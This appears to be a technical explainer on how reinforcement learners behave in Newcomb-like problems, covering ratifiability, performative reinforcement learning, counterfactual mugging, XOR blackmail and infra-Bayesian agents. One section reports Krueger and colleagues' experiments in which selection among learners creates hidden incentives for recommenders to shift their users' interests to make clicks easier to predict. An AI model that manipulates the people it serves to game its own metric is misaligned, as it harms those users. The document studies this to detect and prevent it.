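Whether the learner comes to one-box depends on where its estimates start. If it never explores and always takes the action with the higher estimate, the predictor can foresee every choice, so one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5. If the estimates start at 3 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes, its estimate for two-boxing rises towards 5, and it never tries one-boxing. If they start at 7 and 9, the agent also begins by taking both boxes, but its estimate for two-boxing soon drops below 7. It then takes one box, collects 10, and one-boxes from then on. Starting both estimates at 20 has the same result,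 because the estimate for one-boxing never falls below 10. In general, this agent two-boxes forever only if its estimate for one-boxing starts at 5 or less and its estimate for two-boxing starts higher than its estimate for one-boxing.

A program that ends training as a one-boxer may have started with a high estimate for one-boxing and stopped exploring. It has little or no evidence about two-boxing, and more exploration would have led it to two-box.

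Even weak ratifiability can exclude the best policy. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the rewards for both actions fall sharply as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and the reward for the first action is always 1 higher than for the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time. A learner cannot stay at this policy, because it takes both actions often enough to learn that the first is better. Moving towards the first action then sharply lowers the reward for both.

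### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only to agents that converge, and some never do. The simplest case is an ε-greedy agent in Death in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but an ε-greedy agent always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε. If it keeps exploring while ε shrinks, it cannot converge to any policy. It favours one city until Death's visits have lowered its estimate of that city's value, then favours the other.

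Newcomb's problem can produce similar switching, with a much better result for the agent. Suppose an ε-greedy agent explores in 1% of episodes and estimates the value of each action as the plain average of its past rewards. While it favours one-boxing, with an average close to 10, it almost always finds the opaque box full when it explores by taking both boxes, and it collects 15. After enough of these episodes, two-boxing has the higher average and the agent switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty in 99% of episodes, so two-boxing usually earns only 5. Its average soon falls below that of one-boxing, and the agent switches back.

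Near the crossing point, one reward of 5 is enough to cancel one reward of 15. The agent therefore takes both boxes in roughly 2% of episodes, half of them as experiments and half because two-boxing briefly looked better, and it earns about 9.9 per episode. If the same agent starts out favouring two-boxing, it nearly always continues to favour it, even though it never stops exploring, because the box is empty when it occasionally one-boxes.

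This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the first agent's policy keeps jumping between 99% and 1% one-boxing. Bell and colleagues also show that if exploration fades away and the long-run share of each action settles, all actions with a positive share must pay equally well when the agent always takes them. Always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, so the shares can settle only at all one-boxing or all two-boxing. Their conditions do not rule out all one-boxing. An action can lose its share even if it looks excellent whenever the agent experiments with it, provided that it pays less once the agent has switched to it.

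One-boxing can look better on average here because the agent's policy varies. Suppose an agent plays 100 episodes with a 90% probability of one-boxing and another 100 with a 10% probability. One-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14 in the first set, and they average 1 and 6 in the second. But most of the one-boxing happens in the first set and most of the two-boxing in the second, so over all 200 episodes one-boxing averages 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the agent one-boxes more often when the predictor is more likely to fill the box. Once the policy settles, the recent episodes all come from one policy and the advantage of one-boxing disappears.

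A softmax agent that cools slowly probably cannot keep up this pattern. Its probabilities shift gradually as the two estimates approach each other, so it mixes the two actions for a while. During that time the agent often finds the box empty when it one-boxes, and its estimate for one-boxing falls along with its estimate for two-boxing until it takes both boxes every time. A rough calculation with average rewards gives this result, although it ignores chance fluctuations.

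Bell and colleagues ran simulations of softmax agents on two other problems. The first was an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and it is also optimal, with an average reward of about 6.7. The temperature in round n was n^−α, so a larger α means faster cooling. By round 5,000, the temperature falls from 1 to about 0.08 when α is 0.3 and to about 0.014 when α is 0.5.

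They counted a run as successful if, after 5,000 rounds, the agent's estimate for going to Aleppo was at least 5.5. An agent stuck on always going to Aleppo would have an estimate near 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of a series of cooling rates. For the more closely spaced rates between 0.5 and 0.55, they ran 510,000 each to make sure that an abrupt change in the success rate at 0.5 was real. The agent reliably found the best policy as long as it cooled slowly enough. An agent that cools too fast can stop exploring while its estimate for Damascus is still too low because of an unlucky early visit.

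The second problem was loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing the same move is optimal because every game is then a draw. No such policy is ratifiable, since an agent that always plays rock, for example, would win by switching to paper. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves with equal probability, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy.

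In five runs of a softmax agent with a slowly falling temperature, the policy showed no sign of converging. In five runs of an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.01, the policy cycled. A long stretch of mostly rock made paper look best, a stretch of paper made scissors look best, and so on. Each stretch was longer than the last because the estimates were averages over the whole past and changed more and more slowly. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither agent's policy converges here, and that for the ε-greedy agent even the share of each move never settles, but they could not prove either claim. The ε-greedy agent benefits from not converging. In every episode it plays one move 99% of the time, so it averages about −0.09.

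Softmax agents provably fail to converge in an artificial game called the Repellor Problem. It has three actions and one ratifiable policy, an even mixture of the three. Close to that mixture, the reward for an action rises as the agent takes it more often, so any small imbalance grows. Farther away, the agent cycles among the actions. A ratifiable policy always exists in continuous environments, but a learner may be unable to reach it.

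### Kosoy's claim that learners one-box

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, appears to have reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She has since limited the claim to virtually any reasonable algorithm. Her explanation is that the agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there. This belief would be physically wrong, but nothing in the agent's experience contradicts it.

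The two results concern different predictors, and Kosoy drew most of this distinction in the same discussion. She expects one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, because the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, but two-boxing if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. She pointed out that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random numbers. A predictor that responds to the probability of a choice makes the problem "more difficult", because an agent can hardly discover this from experience.

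The difference matters when a habitual one-boxer takes both boxes as an experiment. If the predictor sees the random numbers, the agent gets a reward of 5 and learns to go back to one box. If the predictor reads the policy, the agent usually gets 15 and learns that two-boxing is better.

Kosoy's claim therefore holds for an action-matching predictor whose accuracy exceeds 0.5005, if the agent explores enough. It also holds for many history-reading predictors if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards and can connect them with earlier choices. Kosoy has in mind agents with a discount factor close to 1. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked her about an agent that meets the predictor so rarely that it discounts the next meeting almost completely. Kosoy answered that this agent should two-box, since it prefers money now. Demski thought something had still gone wrong, because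 the agent could wish it had been a predictable one-boxer.

When the predictor reads the learner's policy, the claim fails for any learner of action values that keeps exploring and settles down. The switching ε-greedy agent is a partial exception. It takes one box in about 98% of episodes, but this depends on its starting values favouring one-boxing, and it does not converge to one-boxing.

Finnveden replied to Kosoy that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment seems to learn the choices that evidential decision theory recommends in most or all situations. But when the predictor reads the learner's policy, an evidential decision theorist who already knows that they will one-box with probability 0.8 learns nothing about the box from the action they then draw, so they would take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. Two-boxing by a trained agent is therefore poor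 evidence that it reasons causally.

### Learners that compare whole policies

A learner can avoid the problem by assigning value to policies instead of actions. In the Newcomb example, an agent could play for a while with x at 0.5, then with x at 0.6, and compare the average rewards. These are 7.5 and 8, which correctly favour more one-boxing, because each average includes the predictor's response to that policy.

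The drawback is that the agent needs about 1,000 episodes at each setting before a gap of 0.5 reaches twice its standard error, because rewards vary a good deal from episode to episode. Comparing the two actions at x = 0.5 takes only about eight tries of each, because their average rewards differ by 5. An agent facing only this problem could try always one-boxing and always two-boxing, but problems with more states have too many policies to try each one. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million policies that never randomise.

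Earlier work on learning in Newcomb's problem mostly assigned value to whole policies, or to whatever else the agent was choosing between. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models random pairings between two populations, predictors and the people they predict. One type of person takes their own predictability into account when calculating expected payoffs, and takes one box. The other type ignores it and takes both boxes. Predictors can see which type they have met, so one-boxers find full boxes and evolution favours them.

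Evolution here selects among types, and a type's success depends partly on how predictors treat it. A learner of action values is misled when it compares one-boxing with an occasional two-boxing that the predictor fails to foresee, but no individual in the model makes that comparison. Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. In that analysis, the predictor sees the type, and the type determines both the forecast and the choice.

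In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considered a simpler rule, which psychologists call the law of effect. In each new problem, the agent does what was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. He shows that an agent who applies this rule to a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up choosing as evidential decision theory recommends. He calls the proof trivial, because the rule ranks options by the average reward that followed them, and evidential decision theory ranks them by expected reward given the choice. Whether the choice caused the reward does not affect either ranking.

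Whether this rule leads to one-boxing depends on what the agent counts as an option. In the record, always one-boxing earned 10 and always two-boxing earned 5 if the options are whole policies, but two-boxing earned 5 more than one-boxing if they are single actions drawn from a settled policy. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) still left open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learners, and cited both earlier papers as preliminary work. The 2021 theorem gives a partial answer for learners of action values.

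Bell and colleagues mention that policies could be compared more efficiently by training a program to predict a policy's expected reward from its description. They thought this could in principle avoid the failures they had found, but considered its practicality unproven. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

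### The same gap in performative reinforcement learning

Most of the later mathematics has appeared under the name "performative reinforcement learning". The 2022 paper *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, also studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. Its main examples are recommender systems, which change how people use a platform, and driverless cars, which change how other people drive.

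They distinguish two kinds of solution. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. A *performatively stable* policy is the best response to the environment it has produced. In a task with one state, stability is the same condition as strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is performatively optimal and always two-boxing is performatively stable.

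Mandal and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example. If the agent takes action *a* with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*, where ε is now a small positive constant that sets how strongly the environment responds. Always taking *b* is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per round. Taking *a* a quarter of the time gives an average of 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally taking the worse action raises the reward for the better one. Newcomb's problem has the same structure with a much larger response.

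Their method is repeated retraining, in which the designer deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for it, and deploys that. They prove that this converges to a stable policy if there is some smoothing and the environment doesn't react too strongly. Without the smoothing, retraining on Newcomb's problem reaches a stable policy in one step. A designer who deploys a one-boxer will observe full boxes and conclude that two-boxing would earn 15. Once the designer deploys a two-boxer, the boxes are empty, and two-boxing is still the best response.

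Researchers have since looked for methods that reach the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the earlier work for accepting stable policies that earn less than the optimal one. Mandal (2026) reports in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that policy-gradient methods published in 2025 converge to the performatively optimal policy under certain regularity conditions. The sign error in the Newcomb example therefore comes from the basic estimate, and a policy-gradient method that includes the environment's response can correct it.

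Mandal then asks how much stability survives when the environment may react abruptly. In that case there may be no single stable policy, so he lets the agent draw a whole policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have earned more on average in the environments that the mixture produced. This comparison ignores how the environment would have responded to the fixed policy.

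In Newcomb's problem, a mixture meets that last condition, and so is stable, only if it never one-boxes. At any x, always two-boxing would earn 5 + 10x in the environment that the current policy produces, which is 5x more than the 5 + 5x that the policy itself earns. Allowing mixtures helps with abrupt environments, but it gives a learner no new way to remain a one-boxer.

For tasks with many states, Mandal finds two distinct stability conditions. Local stability weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state. His learning rule achieves local stability however abruptly the environment reacts, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Global stability also counts improvements in states that only the alternative policy would visit often, and he gives an example in which a locally stable mixture exists but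 every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. The Newcomb task has only one state, so the two conditions coincide, and his rule would drive the average probability of one-boxing to zero.

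## When the reward for a choice arrives in another episode

A learner with a discount factor of 0 ignores later episodes, but its choices can still affect them. The environment may carry something over from one episode to the next, or a separate process may select among learners using rewards that depend on their earlier choices. Learners can then give up immediate reward for later reward, even if their designer built them to maximize only immediate reward.

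### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem with recommender systems in mind. A system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, or by changing who uses the site and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict. They call the second auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that the learner's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A short-sighted learner should have no reason to cause such shifts, since they can improve only its later scores. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether this is true in practice.

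In the test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent cannot observe its previous choice. The first round has no previous choice, so a coin toss is used instead.

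This is also a Newcomb problem, in which cooperating is one-boxing and the predictor copies the agent's last choice. Adding 1 to every reward and then multiplying by 10 gives the payoffs of 10 and 5 that Bell and colleagues use. An agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate, but Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0. Each round is then a separate episode for the learner, so it should defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

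The simplest learner tested has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. Trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, it almost never failed. While its policy is steady, its previous choice doesn't depend on its current one, so defecting looks better by 1/2, just as two-boxing looks better under a policy-reading predictor.

### What selection among learners changed

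Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning programs. It trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of rounds, called the interval, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner's score was its reward in the last round of the interval.

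Many learners now cooperated, although their discount factor was still 0 and the rewards were the same. This failure was more common with larger populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

With an interval of ten rounds, a habitual cooperator scores 0 in round ten because it also cooperated in round nine. A habitual defector scores −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator. Each learner still learns only from immediate rewards, but the score that determines which learners survive reflects their earlier choices.

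Cooperation also persisted when selection took place after every round, which is harder to explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and collects the benefit. They give the start of an example with five agents that always cooperate and do no learning of their own. Continuing it shows how selection removes a defector:

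1. One agent switches to defecting and gets 1/2, while the others get 0. Selection copies it over one of the cooperators.
2. The copy gets 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated. The original defector now gets −1/2. Selection overwrites it with the copy, which leaves two defectors.
3. Both defectors get −1/2 and the three cooperators get 0. Selection turns one defector into a cooperator.
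4. The new cooperator gets −1, because its predecessor defected. Selection overwrites it with another cooperator, so nothing changes.
5. The last defector has the lowest score, and selection turns it into a cooperator.

Selection after every round can preserve cooperation among such agents, but a lone cooperator among defectors cannot start it. The cooperator gets −1 in its first round, compared with −1/2 for the others, and selection removes it immediately. If selection happens every two or more rounds, a lone cooperator can start cooperation, because its score has risen to 0 by the time selection takes place. The learners in the experiment began with random probabilities of defecting, so the populations were mixed from the start.

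To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. This fits their view that a longer scoring period and the correlation are separate causes of cooperation.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task with no actions or rewards. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero next time and therefore easy to predict. Raising the second prediction above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and reduces the next one. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not do this, but those trained with selection in large populations often did.

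### Cooperation without selection

Q-learning sometimes cooperated without selection. Krueger and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1, and estimated the value of each action as a plain average of its past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The cooperation lasted when they extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last forever.

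The averages cover periods of different behaviour, as they do for the ε-greedy agent that keeps switching under a policy-reading predictor. Most cooperative choices follow other cooperative choices and earn 0, while most defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, so the two estimates can stay about equal.

This result depended on an unusual start. The experimenters gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with a reward of −1/2, and set the first "previous choice" to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a short-sighted learner can keep cooperating without selection, but it gives little reason to expect this from an ordinary start.

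### Moving learners between environments

Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Selection depends on learners' relative scores, so helping a rival brings no advantage.

Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

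It worked less well in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Recommendations were therefore certain to change the audience, and the experiment tested whether selection would increase the change. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, selecting for accuracy every ten steps, and ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and their interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones changed their users less with selection than without it.

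Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these shifts, and it impaired learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable here because the audiences diverge, so a recommender moved to another copy may need to behave differently.

### Repeated counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. An agent that sees tails can only lose by paying. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains that an agent using updateless decision theory pays even after seeing tails, because it follows the policy that looked best before it saw the coin.

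Suppose that each toss is an episode and that the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent pays with probability y when asked, she gives it $10,000 on heads with probability y. Its average reward per episode is

½ × 10,000y − ½ × 100y = 4,950y.

Always paying averages $4,950 and always refusing averages $0. But in the episodes where the agent has a choice, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, whatever y is. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, so by Bell and colleagues' theorem, an agent that learns action values and keeps exploring can settle only on refusing. The basic policy-gradient method also moves toward refusing, because it estimates that raising y changes the average reward at a rate of −50, when the true rate is +4,950.

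An action-matching predictor solves this difficulty in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing and the full box then occur in the same episode. It doesn't help in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads the predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent, with the same random numbers, to find out whether the agent would have paid on tails. The $10,000 still arrives in an episode where the agent did nothing. The learner learns a high value for heads, but its estimated value for paying on tails stays at −100.

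Selection among learners could have the opposite effect. Suppose a designer ranks agents by total reward over ten episodes, with separate coin tosses for each agent. An agent that always pays scores lower than one that always refuses only if all ten of its tosses land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Otherwise it earns at least $9,100. Selection on this score would favour agents that pay, even if every agent were learning to refuse.

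A history-reading predictor changes what an individual agent can learn. Suppose that on heads she gives the agent $10,000 if it paid the last time she asked. Each payment then earns $10,000 for every heads before the next tails, and on average there is one. With a discount factor of γ, the expected gain from paying is

10,000 × (γ/2 + γ²/4 + γ³/8 + …) = 10,000γ / (2 − γ).

At a discount factor of 0.9, this is about $8,180 for a payment of $100. Paying is better whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.02.

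The agent also needs a way to connect the payment with the later reward. A Q-learner whose table distinguishes only heads and tails will still refuse to pay. Its update for paying adds the discounted value of the next state to −100, and the table gives that state the same value whether the agent has just paid or refused. If the table also records the agent's last answer, "heads after paying" and "heads after refusing" become separate states, and the agent can learn that the first is worth $10,000 more. The same learner could therefore pay or refuse depending on what its table records, even if the predictor and the rewards stay the same.

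### Repeated XOR blackmail

Vanessa Kosoy holds that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in repeated counterfactual mugging and also in repeated XOR blackmail. In the second problem, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".)

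| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Letter, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Always refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying has no effect on the termites. Being willing to pay only raises the share of episodes in which a letter arrives from 1% to 99%. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing.

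If the blackmailer foresees the agent's action perfectly, a learner of action values will pay. Whenever it receives a letter, either it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, or it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. It learns that paying is better by $999,000, and loses an extra $990 per episode as a result. The benefit of refusing comes in the episodes without a letter, when the learner has nothing to decide.

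If the blackmailer knows only the agent's probability of paying, the same learner will refuse. Its random choice between paying and refusing then carries no information about the termites, so paying after a letter only loses $1,000. Kosoy's claim therefore holds for XOR blackmail when the predictor foresees the action, but not when the prediction is based only on the probability. In counterfactual mugging, the learner refuses with either predictor.

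Kosoy proposed a remedy for XOR blackmail in the 2019 discussion of Finnveden's post. Her learner uses incomplete hypotheses, which describe some features of the environment and leave others open, and it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed reward. One such hypothesis is that termites arrive 1% of the time, regardless of the letter. If this is true, refusing guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000. A rival hypothesis, that paying prevents termites, fits everything the agent observes, but it leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so it cannot guarantee a loss below $1,000,000. The learner therefore ends up refusing.

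Kosoy thought at the time that this method would fail in counterfactual mugging. The agent would have to consider the hypothesis that its reward on heads depends on what it would have done on tails, and she did not see how any agent could learn this from observation. She suggested letting the agent make commitments in advance, so that it could observe how the predictor responds to them. Abram Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, and that she wasn't convinced every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem. A learner that compares whole policies doesn't need commitments, because always paying has a higher average reward.

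### Pseudocausality

By March 2021 Kosoy had changed her mind about counterfactual mugging. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she helped develop from the idea of incomplete hypotheses, "basically solves" both counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* sets out the method for repeated problems. At the start of each episode, the agent treats the predictor's forecast of its policy as completely unknown. If it then acts against the forecast, that course of events is a contradiction, and the calculation gives it no loss at all, which amounts to counting it as the best possible outcome. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. In counterfactual mugging, where the best outcome is $10,000, the averages are:

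| | Forecast: would pay | Forecast: would refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent pays after a forecast of refusal, for example, it gets $0 on heads, while tails produces a contradiction and counts as $10,000, so the average is $5,000. False forecasts never determine the worst case here, so the agent compares the two cases with correct forecasts and pays. The result applies to a learner that already has this description of the problem among its hypotheses. That learner must learn to pay to do nearly as well as the best policy, but it doesn't get the description from the rewards.

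The method is limited to problems that meet a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality. A problem meets it if the outcomes never depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising under its policy. More exactly, if two policies act alike in every situation that can arise when the agent follows the first, the predictor must treat them alike. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because the agent faces the request half the time, whatever its policy. XOR blackmail meets it because payers and refusers both sometimes receive a letter.

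A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is not pseudocausal. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that would take both boxes always finds the second one empty, so it never faces the choice the predictor is penalising it for, and nothing it does can prove the forecast right or wrong. If the predictor also fills the box by accident in 1% of episodes, the agent sometimes does face that choice, and the problem becomes pseudocausal.

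Repetition matters in the version with accidents. Suppose two agents always take both boxes when the second is empty, but when it is full, one takes only that box and the other takes both. If the forecast is that the agent would take both boxes in either case, each agent's worst case in a single episode is $11,000, so the method gives no reason to prefer either. Over two episodes, the one-boxing agent has two chances to contradict the forecast, which raises its worst case to $20,900 per episode, while the other agent's stays at $11,000. The one-boxing agent's advantage grows with further episodes.

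*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, connects the best policy in the agent's model with the best policy in the actual problem. In a later formulation by Kosoy, the two policies match once the problem repeats often enough. Tests of working programs are more limited. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* covers only problems in which the state never changes, which excludes counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail in the forms described here.

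### Making each episode a single choice

A designer who wants each episode to count as a single choice has to make sure nothing carries over between episodes. In the test by Krueger and colleagues, this would mean drawing the "previous choice" at random each round. Defecting would then average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and cooperating would have no later benefit. In a Newcomb environment, the designer would have to erase the predictor's record of past choices. A live recommender system cannot be reset this way because the same users come back.

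The designer must also avoid selecting among learners by their rewards, whether through automatic tuning or by training twenty agents and keeping the one that earned most. Resetting the environment does not remove the effect of selection. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the policy, selection favours consistent one-boxers even if no episode affects the next. A designer who needs selection can run the same training without it and compare the results, as Krueger and colleagues did.

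Finally, the designer has to specify what information the predictor can use. Training changes the agent's policy, so if the predictor can read the policy, its predictions will depend on earlier episodes even after the designer has erased every other record of them. The designer should specify whether the predictor can use the agent's past choices, current probabilities or random numbers, and whether it may forecast the agent's choice in a situation that doesn't arise in the episode, as it does when the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging.

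## One-boxing learned from reward and one-boxing computed from given rules

Researchers have tested Newcomb's problem both with an agent that had to learn from its rewards what the predictor does and with one that was given the rules before the first episode. Each agent took one box when the predictor was accurate enough and both boxes when it wasn't. But they arrived at these choices in such different ways that a new predictor, or an announcement about the old one, would make them behave differently from each other.

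### A learner that starts without the rules

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the problem an undersea setting. Two small leaks open at the same time in a field of oil wells. A repair robot can deal with one, and a person in a one-seat submarine can deal with the other. Radio doesn't carry far under water, so they can't agree on a plan. The robot's payoffs are all costs:

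| | The other repairs | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

A shared repair costs the robot 2,000 in work and minor damage. If it repairs alone, complications from the second leak damage it badly. If nobody repairs anything, the two leaks cause a much bigger spill.

Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. Whatever the other party does, the robot saves 1,000 by not repairing its leak, just as a two-boxer always gains the contents of the transparent box. Adding 4,000 to every payoff and dividing by 200 gives the payoffs that Bell and colleagues use, which are 10 and 0 for repairing and 15 and 5 for not repairing.

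Let p be the probability that the other party's move matches the robot's. The expected payoffs are

repair: p × (−2,000) + (1 − p) × (−4,000) = −4,000 + 2,000p

no repair: p × (−3,000) + (1 − p) × (−1,000) = −1,000 − 2,000p.

The expected payoffs are equal when 4,000p = 3,000, so repairing has the higher expected payoff above an accuracy of 0.75. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.999 for the person in the submarine, because Meyer and colleagues put the loss from a failed solo repair by a human at 1,000,000.

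They introduce p as the chance that the other party will repair, but their formulas make sense only if p is the accuracy of an action-matching predictor. If the other party repaired with probability p whatever the robot did, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every p, and there would be no threshold.

The experiment used two learners. Each kept one value estimate per action, received no other information, and usually took the action with the higher estimate. The first used SARSA with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a random action in 10% of rounds. The second averaged each action's past payoffs to estimate its value. Each learner played 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 runs. For comparison, a third agent calculated the expected payoffs directly.

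The SARSA learner settled on not repairing at low accuracies and on repairing at high accuracies. Around 0.75, it chose more or less at random. The averaging learner also switched around 0.75 and stayed closer to the calculated solution.

The two learners differ mostly because of noise. At an accuracy of 0.8, repairing is better by 200 on average, but payoffs for the same action vary by 2,000 from round to round. With a learning rate of 0.1, a SARSA estimate depends mainly on the last 10 or 20 tries, and this variation alone typically moves it by about 180 in either direction. The averaging learner's estimates move less because it averages hundreds of payoffs, even for the action it rarely takes. The discount factor hardly matters here. The next round is the same whatever the robot does now, so later rewards add about the same amount to the estimates for both actions.

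Meyer and colleagues also ran the game as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two robots, where the other robot repaired with a fixed probability. With the same payoffs, the same learners learned not to repair. When the experimenters rewarded them with the sum of both robots' payoffs, they learned to repair. That sum is −4,000 if both repair, −5,000 if only one does and −6,000 if neither does, so repairing is better whatever the other robot does.

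A learner of this kind has two numbers and a rule for changing them. Nothing in it represents a forecast, another party or a box that is already full. After a repair that cost 2,000, someone with the payoff table could work out that the other party had repaired too, and that leaving the leak would have cost only 1,000. The dominance argument depends on that comparison, which the learner can't make because it doesn't have the table. It repairs at high accuracies without being able to consider the argument for two-boxing.

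### An agent that calculates from the rules

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Manish Aryal and colleagues, the agent starts with a full description of the problem. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's program contains these payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and a formula for how the forecast depends on the agent's policy.

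The agent chooses among policies instead of actions. It has a list of candidates, each with a different probability of one-boxing, and evaluates them as follows:

1. It takes a policy from the list and works out how often the predictor would forecast one-boxing if the agent followed it.
2. It uses this to calculate the policy's average reward.
3. If it has several hypotheses about the environment and no grounds for assigning them probabilities, it repeats the calculation for each and keeps the lowest result.
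4. Once it has done this for the whole list, it adopts the policy with the highest result and draws an action from it.

Let x be the probability of one-boxing and p the predictor's accuracy. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

f = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

The agent collects $10 whenever the opaque box is full, and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes. The policy value is therefore

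10f + (1 − x) = 11 − 10p + x(20p − 11).

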